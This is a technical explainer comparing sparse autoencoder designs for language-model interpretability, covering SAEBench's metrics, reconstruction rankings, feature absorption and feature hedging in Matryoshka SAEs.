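Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their ReLU baselines 50% more latents to match the training compute of their gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues instead held the number of latents equal, at 32,768 in their main comparison of activation rules. They argue that comparing errors between dictionaries of different widths is unfair, because a low error is easier to reach with more latents. With equal numbers of latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and about as well as gated.

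The extra latents worked against the gated SAEs, so their win over ReLU is probably a bit larger than it looks. (An appendix to the gated paper lists the widths the other way round, with 131,072 latents for most of the ReLU SAEs and 196,608 for the gated ones. This is presumably a slip, since it would turn the handicap into an advantage.)

The two papers also used different metrics. The gated paper plots loss recovered against L0. The TopK paper plots squared error, divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, and rejects loss recovered as misleading. To deal with dead latents, the gated paper relied on resampling, while the TopK paper relied on its auxiliary loss and initialisation. This matters for the width comparison too, because a dictionary with many dead latents is narrower than its nominal width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the number of dead latents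 varied from run to run with few visible patterns.

Comparing JumpReLU with BatchTopK raises a different problem, which is matching their L0. In the BatchTopK paper, Bussmann and colleagues object that the JumpReLU paper compared SAEs with significantly different L0, because it picked the ones closest to the desired L0 from a set of trained SAEs. They tuned the JumpReLU penalty to match L0 more closely, but the ranking still depended on the model and the metric. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both squared error and the language model's loss. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error at $k = 16$, $32$ and $64$. It also increased the language model's loss less at $k = 16$, but JumpReLU increased it less at $32$ and $64$.

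In SAEBench, a change of training recipe reversed how ReLU SAEs ranked on feature absorption. In the benchmark's first release, in December 2024, they seemed to suffer less from absorption than the newer designs. The team then retrained them, replacing the original 2023 recipe with the length-weighted L1 penalty. Karvonen and colleagues report on the benchmark's web page that the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents. Presumably a dictionary with many dead latents has fewer specific latents that could fire in place of the general ones.

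### The SAEBench suite

For the second release, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs: ReLU, p-annealing, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They trained each design at three widths (4k, 16k and 65k latents) and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They used residual stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. A full grid of these settings would contain 252 SAEs, which fits the paper's count of "over 200".

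Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text, in the same order, so that no design got an easier sequence of batches than another. With batches of 2,048 tokens, training took about 244,000 steps. Activations from neighbouring tokens are similar, so the training code mixes them by drawing at random from a buffer of 250,000 activations, which it refills whenever half are gone.

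All SAEs also use the same learning rate and schedule. They are initialized the same way, with matching encoder and decoder directions, as in the TopK paper. Karvonen and colleagues found this important for avoiding dead latents. Before training, they rescale the activations so that their mean squared length is 1, which makes one set of hyperparameters more likely to suit both language models. After training, they fold the scaling constant into the SAE's weights.

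These controls equalise width and data but not compute. A gated SAE makes its second pass through the decoder, and a Matryoshka SAE takes about 50% longer to train than a plain BatchTopK SAE. Someone with a fixed amount of compute could use the difference to train a wider ReLU or BatchTopK dictionary. Any bias from this would favour gated and Matryoshka SAEs, but neither came near the top on reconstruction.

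Using the same hyperparameters for every design may also favor some designs or widths over others. SAEBench uses a learning rate of 0.0003 throughout, but Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which their TopK SAEs still converged fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. If that held here, the limit at 65k latents would be a quarter of the limit at 4k. Tuning every design separately would have multiplied the number of training runs and again raised the question of whether each design had received equal care.

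### Whether 500 million tokens is enough

A short training run could favour designs that learn quickly over designs that end up better. To see how much the length of training mattered, Karvonen and colleagues scored their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B before training and after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many of the metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that.

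This makes it less likely that longer training would change the rankings much, at least for those two designs at that width. The researchers warn that a small numerical gain can hide a large qualitative one, and that longer training may be worthwhile for larger dictionaries. The TopK paper supports the second warning. On GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so a dictionary with 65k latents would need about 2.3 times as many tokens as one with 16k. The headline comparisons in SAEBench use the 65k dictionaries, but the paper shows no such training curves for them.

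### Comparing curves instead of points

TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs match or come close to their target L0. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the other four designs, whose penalties set L0 only indirectly, may miss their targets. Such misses presumably explain why they describe the suite as reaching an L0 of about 1,000 although the highest target is 640.

Missing the target L0 matters because reconstruction improves as more latents fire. Suppose a TopK SAE has an L0 of 40 and leaves 26% of the variance unexplained, while the gated SAE meant to match it has an L0 of 60 and leaves 24%. The gated SAE has the lower error, but it also used 50% more latents. To compare the designs, we need a second gated SAE, say with an L0 of 30 and 30% of the variance unexplained. In such cases, Gao and colleagues drew straight lines between points on logarithmic axes. Doing the same with these invented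 numbers gives the gated design about 27.3% at an L0 of 40, so TopK is slightly better there.

With six SAEs per curve, one can do this over a wide range and more easily spot an SAE that trained badly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Many of the benchmark's other scores also correlate strongly with L0, so an apparent improvement in any of them may only reflect a difference in sparsity between the new SAE and the old one.

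The charts also include principal component analysis (PCA) as an extreme case. PCA finds no more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. Treating each direction as a latent gives perfect reconstruction, but nearly every latent is active on every token. The L0 is therefore about equal to the number of dimensions, so the code isn't sparse.

### Eight scores that stay separate

SAEBench scores each SAE on eight metrics, in four groups:

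| Metric | Group | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstruction | How much predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Interpretability | How well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it |
| k-sparse probing | Concept detection | How well $k$ latents predict a labelled concept |
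| Feature absorption | Concept detection | How far specific latents have taken over from a general one |
| RAVEL | Disentanglement | Whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity and leaves its others alone |
| Unlearning | Disentanglement | How far suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology while sparing other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Disentanglement | Whether deleting a few latents rids a biased classifier of an unwanted cue |
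| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Disentanglement | Whether deleting one class's latents harms only that class's classifier |

Running all eight metrics on a 16k SAE for Gemma 2 2B takes about 110 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after some setup that the SAEs share. RAVEL takes 45 of those minutes. All but the first two metrics in the table need labelled concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues don't merge the scores into one, partly because people use SAEs for different purposes. Someone who wants readable latents, for example, may not care much about reconstruction. The metrics also differ in scale and noise, so an average would depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with SAEs.

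The ranking of SAEs can depend on how their metrics are averaged. Suppose one SAE scores 0.98 on loss recovered and 0.60 on absorption, and another scores 0.96 and 0.90, where higher is better on both. The second has the higher average, 0.93 to 0.79. But loss recovered hardly varies between SAEs, so one could reasonably rescale each metric to give the worse SAE 0 and the better one 1. The two SAEs would then tie. Neither way of averaging is wrong, and the benchmark has no principled way to choose between them.

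### What loss recovered can distinguish

The reconstruction ranking uses loss recovered. This score is 100% minus the loss that the SAE's reconstruction adds, expressed as a percentage of the loss that setting the activation to zero adds. In the earlier example, the reconstruction added 0.4 and zeroing added 8, so the SAE recovered 95%. A second SAE that added twice as much loss would still recover 90%.

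The scores look good because setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction is a big improvement. Gao and colleagues object to the metric for this reason. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

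Their objection is a good reason not to conclude from a score of 98% that little is missing, but it matters less for a ranking. For a given model, layer and test text, the ordinary loss and the loss with the activation set to zero are the same for every SAE, so the SAE that adds the least loss always scores highest. Any other baseline would give the same order. Zeroing adds so much loss that real differences between scores look small. It helps to compare the shortfalls from 100% instead, since an SAE that recovers 98% adds half as much loss as one that recovers 96%.

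The score also depends on the text used to measure it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found one site in the larger Gemma 7B model where loss recovered exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. Their text differed from the model's original training data, and at that site even replacing the activation with its average reduced the loss. SAEBench measures loss recovered on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, rather than on The Pile, so the text changes between training and testing in the same way for every design.

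### The order of the seven designs

Karvonen and colleagues base their main comparison on the 65k SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, because the designs differ more clearly at larger widths. When L0 is below 100, the order from best to worst reconstruction is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU, with clear gaps. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of the designs reconstruct about equally well, and only p-annealing and ReLU do worse. The reconstruction trends are similar on Pythia-160M.

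Gaps of this kind should close as SAEs use more latents per token. If an SAE can use only 20 latents on an average token, each poorly chosen latent noticeably worsens the reconstruction. With 300, the last few latents contribute little, so it matters less which ones they are.

The two designs that still lag are the only two whose penalty acts directly on the size of the activations used in the reconstruction, so shrinkage probably contributes to the gap. It should be worst at low L0, because making a code sparser requires a larger penalty, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that shrinkage in ReLU SAEs grew with the penalty. But in their experiments, correcting shrinkage alone closed only a small part of the gap between ReLU and gated SAEs, and most of the gated SAE's advantage came from learning better directions.

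ReLU's last place is the best-supported part of the ranking, since it matches the results in the gated and TopK papers despite the differences between the studies. Bussmann and colleagues also found BatchTopK's lead over TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. This lead is expected, because BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens.

JumpReLU's third place is harder to explain by its design. A finished BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents have the same threshold, so a JumpReLU SAE could in principle reconstruct at least as well at the same L0. If it does worse, the cause must be in the training, possibly the narrow window from which each threshold gets its training signal.

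The BatchTopK paper reports that JumpReLU preserved the language model's loss better than BatchTopK at an L0 near 32 and 64, the reverse of SAEBench's ranking on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Its dictionaries were a quarter as wide as SAEBench's, at 16,384 latents, and the training text was OpenWebText. The number of training steps was the same, but each batch had twice as many tokens, which would put more of them inside JumpReLU's window. Any of these differences might account for the reversal. The order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU thus seems to depend on the training recipe, even though the result is clear for the recipe SAEBench used.

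The reconstruction ranking is also a weak predictor of performance on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs rank only fifth on reconstruction at low L0 but lead on most of the tests that involve concepts.

### What Matryoshka SAEs lose

In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues measured this reduction in reconstruction quality against the SAEBench baselines, training their own SAEs with the same data order and hyperparameters. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The Matryoshka SAE left 30% unexplained, compared with 28% for the BatchTopK SAE, so its squared error was about 7% higher. Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs across the tested range of L0.

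The gap was smaller for the language model's own loss, where Matryoshka SAEs came close to the other designs, especially at larger L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested dictionaries may capture the parts of the activation that the model uses, and that the variance they miss is mostly variance it doesn't use. This is possible, since missing unused variance would worsen reconstruction without raising the model's loss. But most designs in SAEBench have a similar effect on the loss once L0 is above 100, so catching up there isn't strong evidence that the Matryoshka latents are special. Catching up at an L0 of 20 or 40, where SAEBench still shows clear gaps, would be stronger evidence.

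Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well when their loss favours the small prefixes more strongly. A BatchTopK SAE is the special case with a single prefix, the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained several versions between that and the ordinary Matryoshka SAE, in shorter runs of 200 million tokens. One version weighted each prefix's error in proportion to the number of latents the prefix adds. With prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each, so the full reconstruction counts for more. The weighted version matched BatchTopK on the language model's loss, where the ordinary Matryoshka SAE did worse, but lost some of the Matryoshka advantage on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

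Changing the number of prefixes had a similar effect. Three prefixes gave better loss recovered than the standard five but did worse on the same two concept metrics. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further, but loss recovered was much worse and the latents were less interpretable. The researchers chose five as a reasonable balance. Matryoshka's fifth place was therefore measured at one particular setting, and an experimenter who cares more about reconstruction can move the design closer to BatchTopK.

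"Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders" also tests how well the prefixes work as standalone SAEs. It compares one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, used whole and cut off at four smaller sizes down to 2,304, with separate BatchTopK SAEs trained at each of the five sizes with matching L0. The separate SAEs explained more variance. The difference in the language model's loss shrank as the prefixes grew. Training a separate SAE is therefore still better for reconstruction from a small dictionary, although the Matryoshka SAE provides all five sizes from a single run.

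## Feature absorption and the advantage of nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs have slightly worse reconstruction but less feature absorption. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction in those cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem and found it in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Matryoshka SAEs lead SAEBench's absorption metric by a wide margin. But the nested loss that reduces absorption also encourages feature hedging, a different fault that this metric doesn't measure.

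### How sparsity causes absorption

Absorption arises when one feature implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of pigs, which are all mammals. Ideally, an SAE would have one latent that fires on all mammals and another that fires on pigs, so that both fire on a pig. But the pig latent already implies that a mammal is present. The SAE can therefore use one fewer active latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent's decoder direction and switching off the mammal latent whenever a pig appears, which leaves the mammal latent firing only on mammals other than pigs.

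Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss of a ReLU SAE. Let $u$ be the direction of the mammal feature and $v$ the direction of the pig feature, perpendicular and each of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much absorption there is:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
| Pig | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

For a cow, the activation vector is $u$. The mammal latent has activation 1 and the pig latent is off, so the reconstruction is exact. For a pig, the vector is $u + v$. The mammal latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the pig latent has activation 1, which gives

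$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

The reconstruction is again exact for every value of $\delta$. But the activations on a pig sum to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, and training favours $\delta = 1$.

In the proof, the pig latent's decoder direction can grow from length 1 to about 1.41. Most SAEs either fix that length or include it in the penalty. Absorption still lowers the loss in both cases, because the penalty on a pig becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

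TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they limit or penalise the number of active latents. A small amount of absorption has no benefit for them, because two latents still fire on a pig. Once absorption turns the mammal latent off, JumpReLU's penalty is smaller, and TopK and BatchTopK can activate another latent instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs as well as in SAEs with an L1 penalty.

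Absorption is more troublesome than ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found that the feature for tokens starting with L had split into two latents, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Each is easy to describe, and together they cover the concept. An absorbed latent, by contrast, has exceptions that look arbitrary. It might fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and miss the other 5%. Someone who looked only at the text where it fires most strongly would probably not notice the misses, and would be wrong to treat the latent's failure to fire as evidence that the concept is absent.

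### The S latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because the correct first letter of every token is known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream activations at the new word's token and trained a linear probe on them for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier, and its weights give a direction that represents the letter.

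One of the first Gemma Scope SAEs, at layer 3 with 16k latents, had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

This second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, its activation was about five times the main latent's usual activation, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the main latent normally would.

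The researchers tested whether the model used this part of the "short" latent by setting individual latents to zero and measuring how far the model still scored S above the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from its decoder direction and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the model's information about the first letter passed through the absorbed part of the latent. The rest of the latent's direction, which presumably represents the word's meaning, made little difference.

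### From single cases to a score

The original absorption metric used the same kind of intervention. A token counted as absorbed if the probe detected the letter, all the main latents for that letter were off, and a different latent aligned with the probe affected spelling much more than any other latent did. Chanin and colleagues expected the metric to underestimate absorption because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, and intervening at the original token has little effect.

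David Chanin and Demian Till built a different version for SAEBench that compares directions instead of intervening on the model. It trains the letter probes on 80% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space. For each letter, it then chooses up to ten main latents, starting with the one that best predicts the letter and adding others one at a time as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Both L latents in the earlier example can therefore count as main latents, so harmless splitting doesn't count as absorption.

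The other 20% of the tokens are for testing. Let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A latent with activation $h_i$ and unit decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $h_i \, d_i \cdot w$ to the letter direction. Write $M$ for the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ for the total contribution of the absorbing latents, which are other latents with positive contributions. A token counts as a case of absorption under three conditions:

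1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
2. The main latents contribute less than the activation contains, so $M < x \cdot w$.
3. The absorbing latents contribute at least a chosen share of what the activation contains, so $A / (x \cdot w) \ge \tau$.

The score for that token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

Suppose the activation has 10 units of the letter direction, of which the main latents contribute 4 and the absorbing latents 5. The token's score is 5/(4 + 5), or about 0.56. If the main latents were off, it would be 1. A token scores 0 if the probe classifies it correctly but it fails either of the other conditions. The final score is the mean over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and SAEBench's charts show one minus this mean so that higher is better. Averaging the token above with three that score 0 gives a mean of 0.14, which the chart would show as 0.86.

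The third condition has little effect at the settings SAEBench uses. The threshold $\tau$ is zero, and any latent outside the main group can count as absorbing, however weakly it aligns with the probe. Suppose the main latents contribute 9 of the 10 units, 30 unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each, and some others contribute a total of −2. The formula ignores the negative contributions and gives a score of 3/12, or 0.25, although the main latents account for nearly all of the total.

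The mean score is therefore better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how often a latent fails. Even the comparison could be slightly biased towards Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found that the decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs overlap much less, which may reduce these small accidental contributions.

### Results by architecture

Among the 65k SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption and ReLU SAEs have the most. SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently do better than gated SAEs, although gated SAEs reconstruct better. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30–40% on absorption and SCR, but don't specify whether this is in percentage points or a relative difference. The lead is clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200.

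The Matryoshka paper gives more exact figures for an L0 of 40:

| Design | Absorption rate | Latents needed per first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.05 | 1 |
| BatchTopK | 0.49 | 3 |

This is a fair test of the nested loss because both designs use the same activation rule, dictionary width and training data. However, the absorption rate may not be the same measure as the fractional score above. Bussmann and colleagues describe it as measuring when the main latents fail to activate, which suggests that it leaves out cases where they activate weakly.

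The type of sparsity penalty may partly explain the ranking of the weaker designs. Even slight absorption lowers an L1 penalty, whereas absorption lowers the count of active latents only when the general latent switches off completely. P-annealing moves away from an L1 penalty during training, while ReLU and gated SAEs keep theirs. But limiting the count does not prevent absorption by itself, since BatchTopK still has an absorption rate of 0.49.

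The SCR margin warrants more caution than the absorption margin. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated the SAEBench tests on a single SAE with different random seeds and concluded that SCR scores should be averaged over several seeds. Even a large SCR difference between two SAEs is therefore more convincing if it holds across repeated runs.

A bigger limitation of the absorption results is that they cover only spelling. SAEBench tests one concept for each letter of the alphabet and doesn't test hierarchies of meaning, such as pigs and mammals. Spelling is convenient because its hierarchy has no exceptions, so the token "short" always starts with S. Hierarchies of meaning are often looser, and a model may represent them differently. An SAE that does well on first letters could still have a mammal latent that fails to fire on many mammals.

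The test also requires a model that represents spelling well. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on the smaller Pythia-160M for absorption and the other metrics that use labelled concepts. They attribute this to the model's weaker representations of those concepts, including spelling.

### Why nesting helps

In a Matryoshka SAE, the mammal latent from the pig example will probably be in the first prefix because the mammal feature is common. The pig latent will probably come later. The first prefix then has to reconstruct pigs without the pig latent, and it can represent the mammal part only if the mammal latent fires.

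When the mammal latent fires on a pig, the first prefix reconstructs $u$ but misses $v$, for a squared error of 1. If absorption keeps the mammal latent off, the prefix misses both and the error is 2. Every prefix that ends before the pig latent has the same extra error. If the pig latent is in the fourth of five groups, absorption adds 3 to the Matryoshka loss on every pig, one for each of the first three prefixes, but adds nothing to the loss of a plain BatchTopK SAE.

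This protection depends on the two latents being in different groups. If they are in the same group, every prefix contains either both or neither, and absorption is penalized no more than in an ordinary SAE. In the Matryoshka paper's SAE with 65,536 latents, the last group holds more than half of the dictionary, so a rare general feature and its still rarer special cases can easily end up there together. Smaller groups should make this less likely, which may be why ten prefixes gave slightly less absorption than five.

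Bussmann and colleagues also found an example of the benefit outside spelling in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because the name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also kept a general latent that covered both. This is only one example, but it matches what the argument for nesting predicts.

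### Feature hedging

The argument also depends on a narrow prefix learning the mammal direction cleanly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that it doesn't. When a dictionary has no room for a pig latent, it can lower its error by mixing some of the pig direction into the mammal latent, which the paper calls feature hedging.

A dictionary with a single latent is enough to show why. Suppose 10% of tokens involve pigs, 30% involve other mammals and the rest involve neither. These are the frequencies in one of the paper's toy examples. For simplicity, assume that the latent's activation is the dot product of the token's vector with the latent's direction, and that there is no bias or sparsity penalty. The squared errors are then:

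| Direction of the latent | Error on another mammal | Error on a pig | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal only | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Mammal plus 0.3 of pig | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The mixed direction fits every other mammal slightly worse, but it fits pigs so much better that the average error falls by about 30%. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this because pigs are always mammals, so the extra pig component doesn't make the latent fire on any more tokens.

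Absorption comes from the pressure towards sparsity, requires features that form a hierarchy, and gets worse in wider dictionaries. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, requires only that features be correlated, and gets worse in narrower dictionaries. If two features are negatively correlated, hedging gives the latent for one a negative component of the other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each of several trained SAEs and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the new latents on the same tokens. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones relative to the copy, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect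 was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. The old latent had apparently been covering part of the more specific style-sheet feature.

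These results matter for Matryoshka SAEs because their early prefixes are effectively narrow SAEs. The first prefix in the Matryoshka paper has 2,048 latents, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues measured the most hedging. SAEBench's absorption score wouldn't reveal this hedging, since it measures only contributions along the letter direction. An S latent could get a perfect score by firing on every word starting with S, even if its decoder direction also contained parts of several unrelated features.

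### The balanced Matryoshka variant

Absorption subtracts some of the pig direction from the mammal latent's encoder row, and hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving each prefix its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

This version is for BatchTopK, which has no sparsity penalty. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, while setting every weight except the full dictionary's to 0 gives a plain BatchTopK SAE. In a toy hierarchy with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller prefix gave latents that matched the true features almost perfectly.

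They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix had a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight. A fraction of 0.75, for example, gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for each fraction, so a lucky run is less likely to explain the results.

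A fraction of about 0.75 beat both the ordinary Matryoshka SAE and the plain SAE on TPP, k-sparse probing and feature splitting, and still did well on absorption, but SCR scores were better at higher fractions. Chanin and colleagues had expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing, and couldn't fully explain the difference. Their smallest prefix was a sixteenth as wide as the Matryoshka paper's. Hedging is worse in narrow dictionaries, so balancing may help less when the first prefix is wider.

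The weighted version in the Matryoshka paper roughly halves the weight at each step down, which corresponds to a fraction of about 0.5. It did worse on absorption and SCR, the metrics where the results of Chanin and colleagues suggest lower weights should do worst. A milder reduction might have given Bussmann and colleagues better results, particularly on TPP and probing.

They also tested the opposite extreme, in which the larger reconstructions do not affect how the smaller prefixes learn. This is equivalent to giving the smaller prefixes overwhelming weight. Absorption improved at low L0, but loss recovered, k-sparse probing and SCR all got worse. Hedging could explain these declines, because training then does nothing to remove from the early latents the parts of specific features that later latents represent. The SCR result also suggests that weighting the smaller prefixes more heavily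 improves that metric only up to a point.

A single weight can't balance absorption against hedging for every specific feature, because some are more common than others. In another toy hierarchy, the specific features accompanied the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. The best weight that Chanin and colleagues found, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest feature and slight hedging of the most common one. They suggest learning a separate balance for each latent but did not test this.

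## Finding, editing, removing and describing concepts

SAEBench's absorption score covers only the first letters of words. Six other metrics cover a wider range of concepts, such as professions, languages and the countries that cities belong to. On the 65k dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on k-sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP when L0 was between 40 and 200. Above 200, they were often no better than other designs. No architecture was clearly best on automated interpretability or unlearning at any L0.

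ReLU SAEs did worst on RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The other five designs came in between, and Karvonen and colleagues say on the benchmark's web page that they are often difficult to tell apart. Replacing ReLU with any of the five improves results on these three metrics, but the choice among them seems to matter little.

### Detecting a concept with one latent

The k-sparse probing test consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a biography's profession, a review's sentiment or the language of a speech. For each text, the test averages every latent's activation over the tokens. It then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. A high score with $k = 1$ means a single latent is enough to recognise the concept, which is the easiest case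 for a person reading the dictionary.

Matryoshka SAEs led on one-latent probing at an L0 between 40 and 200, but ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best scores overall. This is the only metric on which Karvonen and colleagues found ReLU SAEs ahead, and they don't explain it. ReLU SAEs may do well here because probing doesn't penalise their main faults. The classifier can rescale activations that shrinkage has reduced, and averaging over a whole text reduces the effect of occasional weak false positives.

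Neither lead is large, and scores on this metric vary little across designs, widths or values of L0. All the SAEs scored well above the 65% reached by a classifier that uses one coordinate of the residual stream. Their advantage over PCA was modest with one latent and much larger with five. Gao and colleagues had already called their probing metric "quite noisy", although it averaged results over 61 tasks.

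The test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative texts, but that latent isn't always the best classifier. Suppose half the texts are positive. One latent fires with an activation of 1 on 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones, and another fires with an activation of 10 on 20% of the positive texts and never on negative ones. The averages differ by 0.8 for the first latent and by 2 for the second, so the test picks the second, even though it classifies only 60% of the texts correctly, compared with 90% for the first. A dictionary can therefore contain a good latent for a concept and still score poorly.

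### Why accounts of the probing lead differ

Published assessments of Matryoshka SAEs' probing performance became more favourable within a few months. The first results, in December 2024, were mixed. In March 2025, the SAEBench web page called Matryoshka SAEs "near best" on probing. The SAEBench paper lists probing among the metrics on which they got the best scores. Bussmann and colleagues give the most favourable account, reporting that Matryoshka SAEs did best at lower L0 and beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested.

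The later results differ from the first mainly in which SAEs were compared. The December comparison used one Matryoshka dictionary at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared it and four of its prefixes with separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same sizes. Four of the five comparisons were thus between a prefix and an SAE trained only at that size. For the later paper, Bussmann and colleagues compared full 65k dictionaries at layer 12 with the six other designs in SAEBench, at an L0 from 20 to 320. The later comparison is a better test of the design as people would normally use it.

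The December results are also hard to interpret because the Matryoshka scores didn't rise steadily with prefix size. Each prefix contains all the latents of the smaller ones, so the best available latent for a concept can't get worse as the prefix grows. The researchers suspected that the rule for picking latents was at fault. This is plausible because the rule can select a worse latent over a better one, and a larger prefix contains more latents that it could wrongly select.

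The difference between "near best" and "best" is smaller and may come from the range of L0. The web page describes SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, while the paper emphasises those between 40 and 200. The scores are so close that another design could be slightly ahead at a few points without changing the overall result. The wording does affect the headline result, however. The web page says that Matryoshka SAEs perform best on five of the eight metrics, but it then lists four and adds that they are near best on probing, so the fifth win is close to a tie.

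### Editing one attribute of an entity

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. For example, a language model can correctly state that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The test runs the SAE on the tokens for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and inserts the resulting reconstruction into the model. If the latents for country are separate from those for language, the model should complete a sentence about Paris's country with "Japan" and still answer "French" for its language.

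The score averages a cause score, which measures how often the intended attribute changes, and an isolation score, which measures how often the others stay the same. Copying no latents would give perfect isolation but no effect, and copying all of them would do roughly the reverse, so a high score requires the SAE to separate the attributes. SAEBench tests the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel Prize winners. It trains a binary mask on 7,000 examples to select which latents to copy, then measures the score on 3,000 others. For comparison, a method that learns its own directions for the task, instead of using an SAE's, scores 0.87.

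Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores at an L0 between 40 and 200, and ReLU SAEs had the worst. When a test changes some latents, it can add the SAE's original reconstruction error back afterwards, so that only the chosen latents affect the result. Karvonen and colleagues leave the error out for RAVEL because including it often lowered scores by about 0.02. The language model therefore runs on the reconstruction alone. This made it slightly harder for Matryoshka SAEs to lead, because they reconstruct less accurately than several of the other SAEs.

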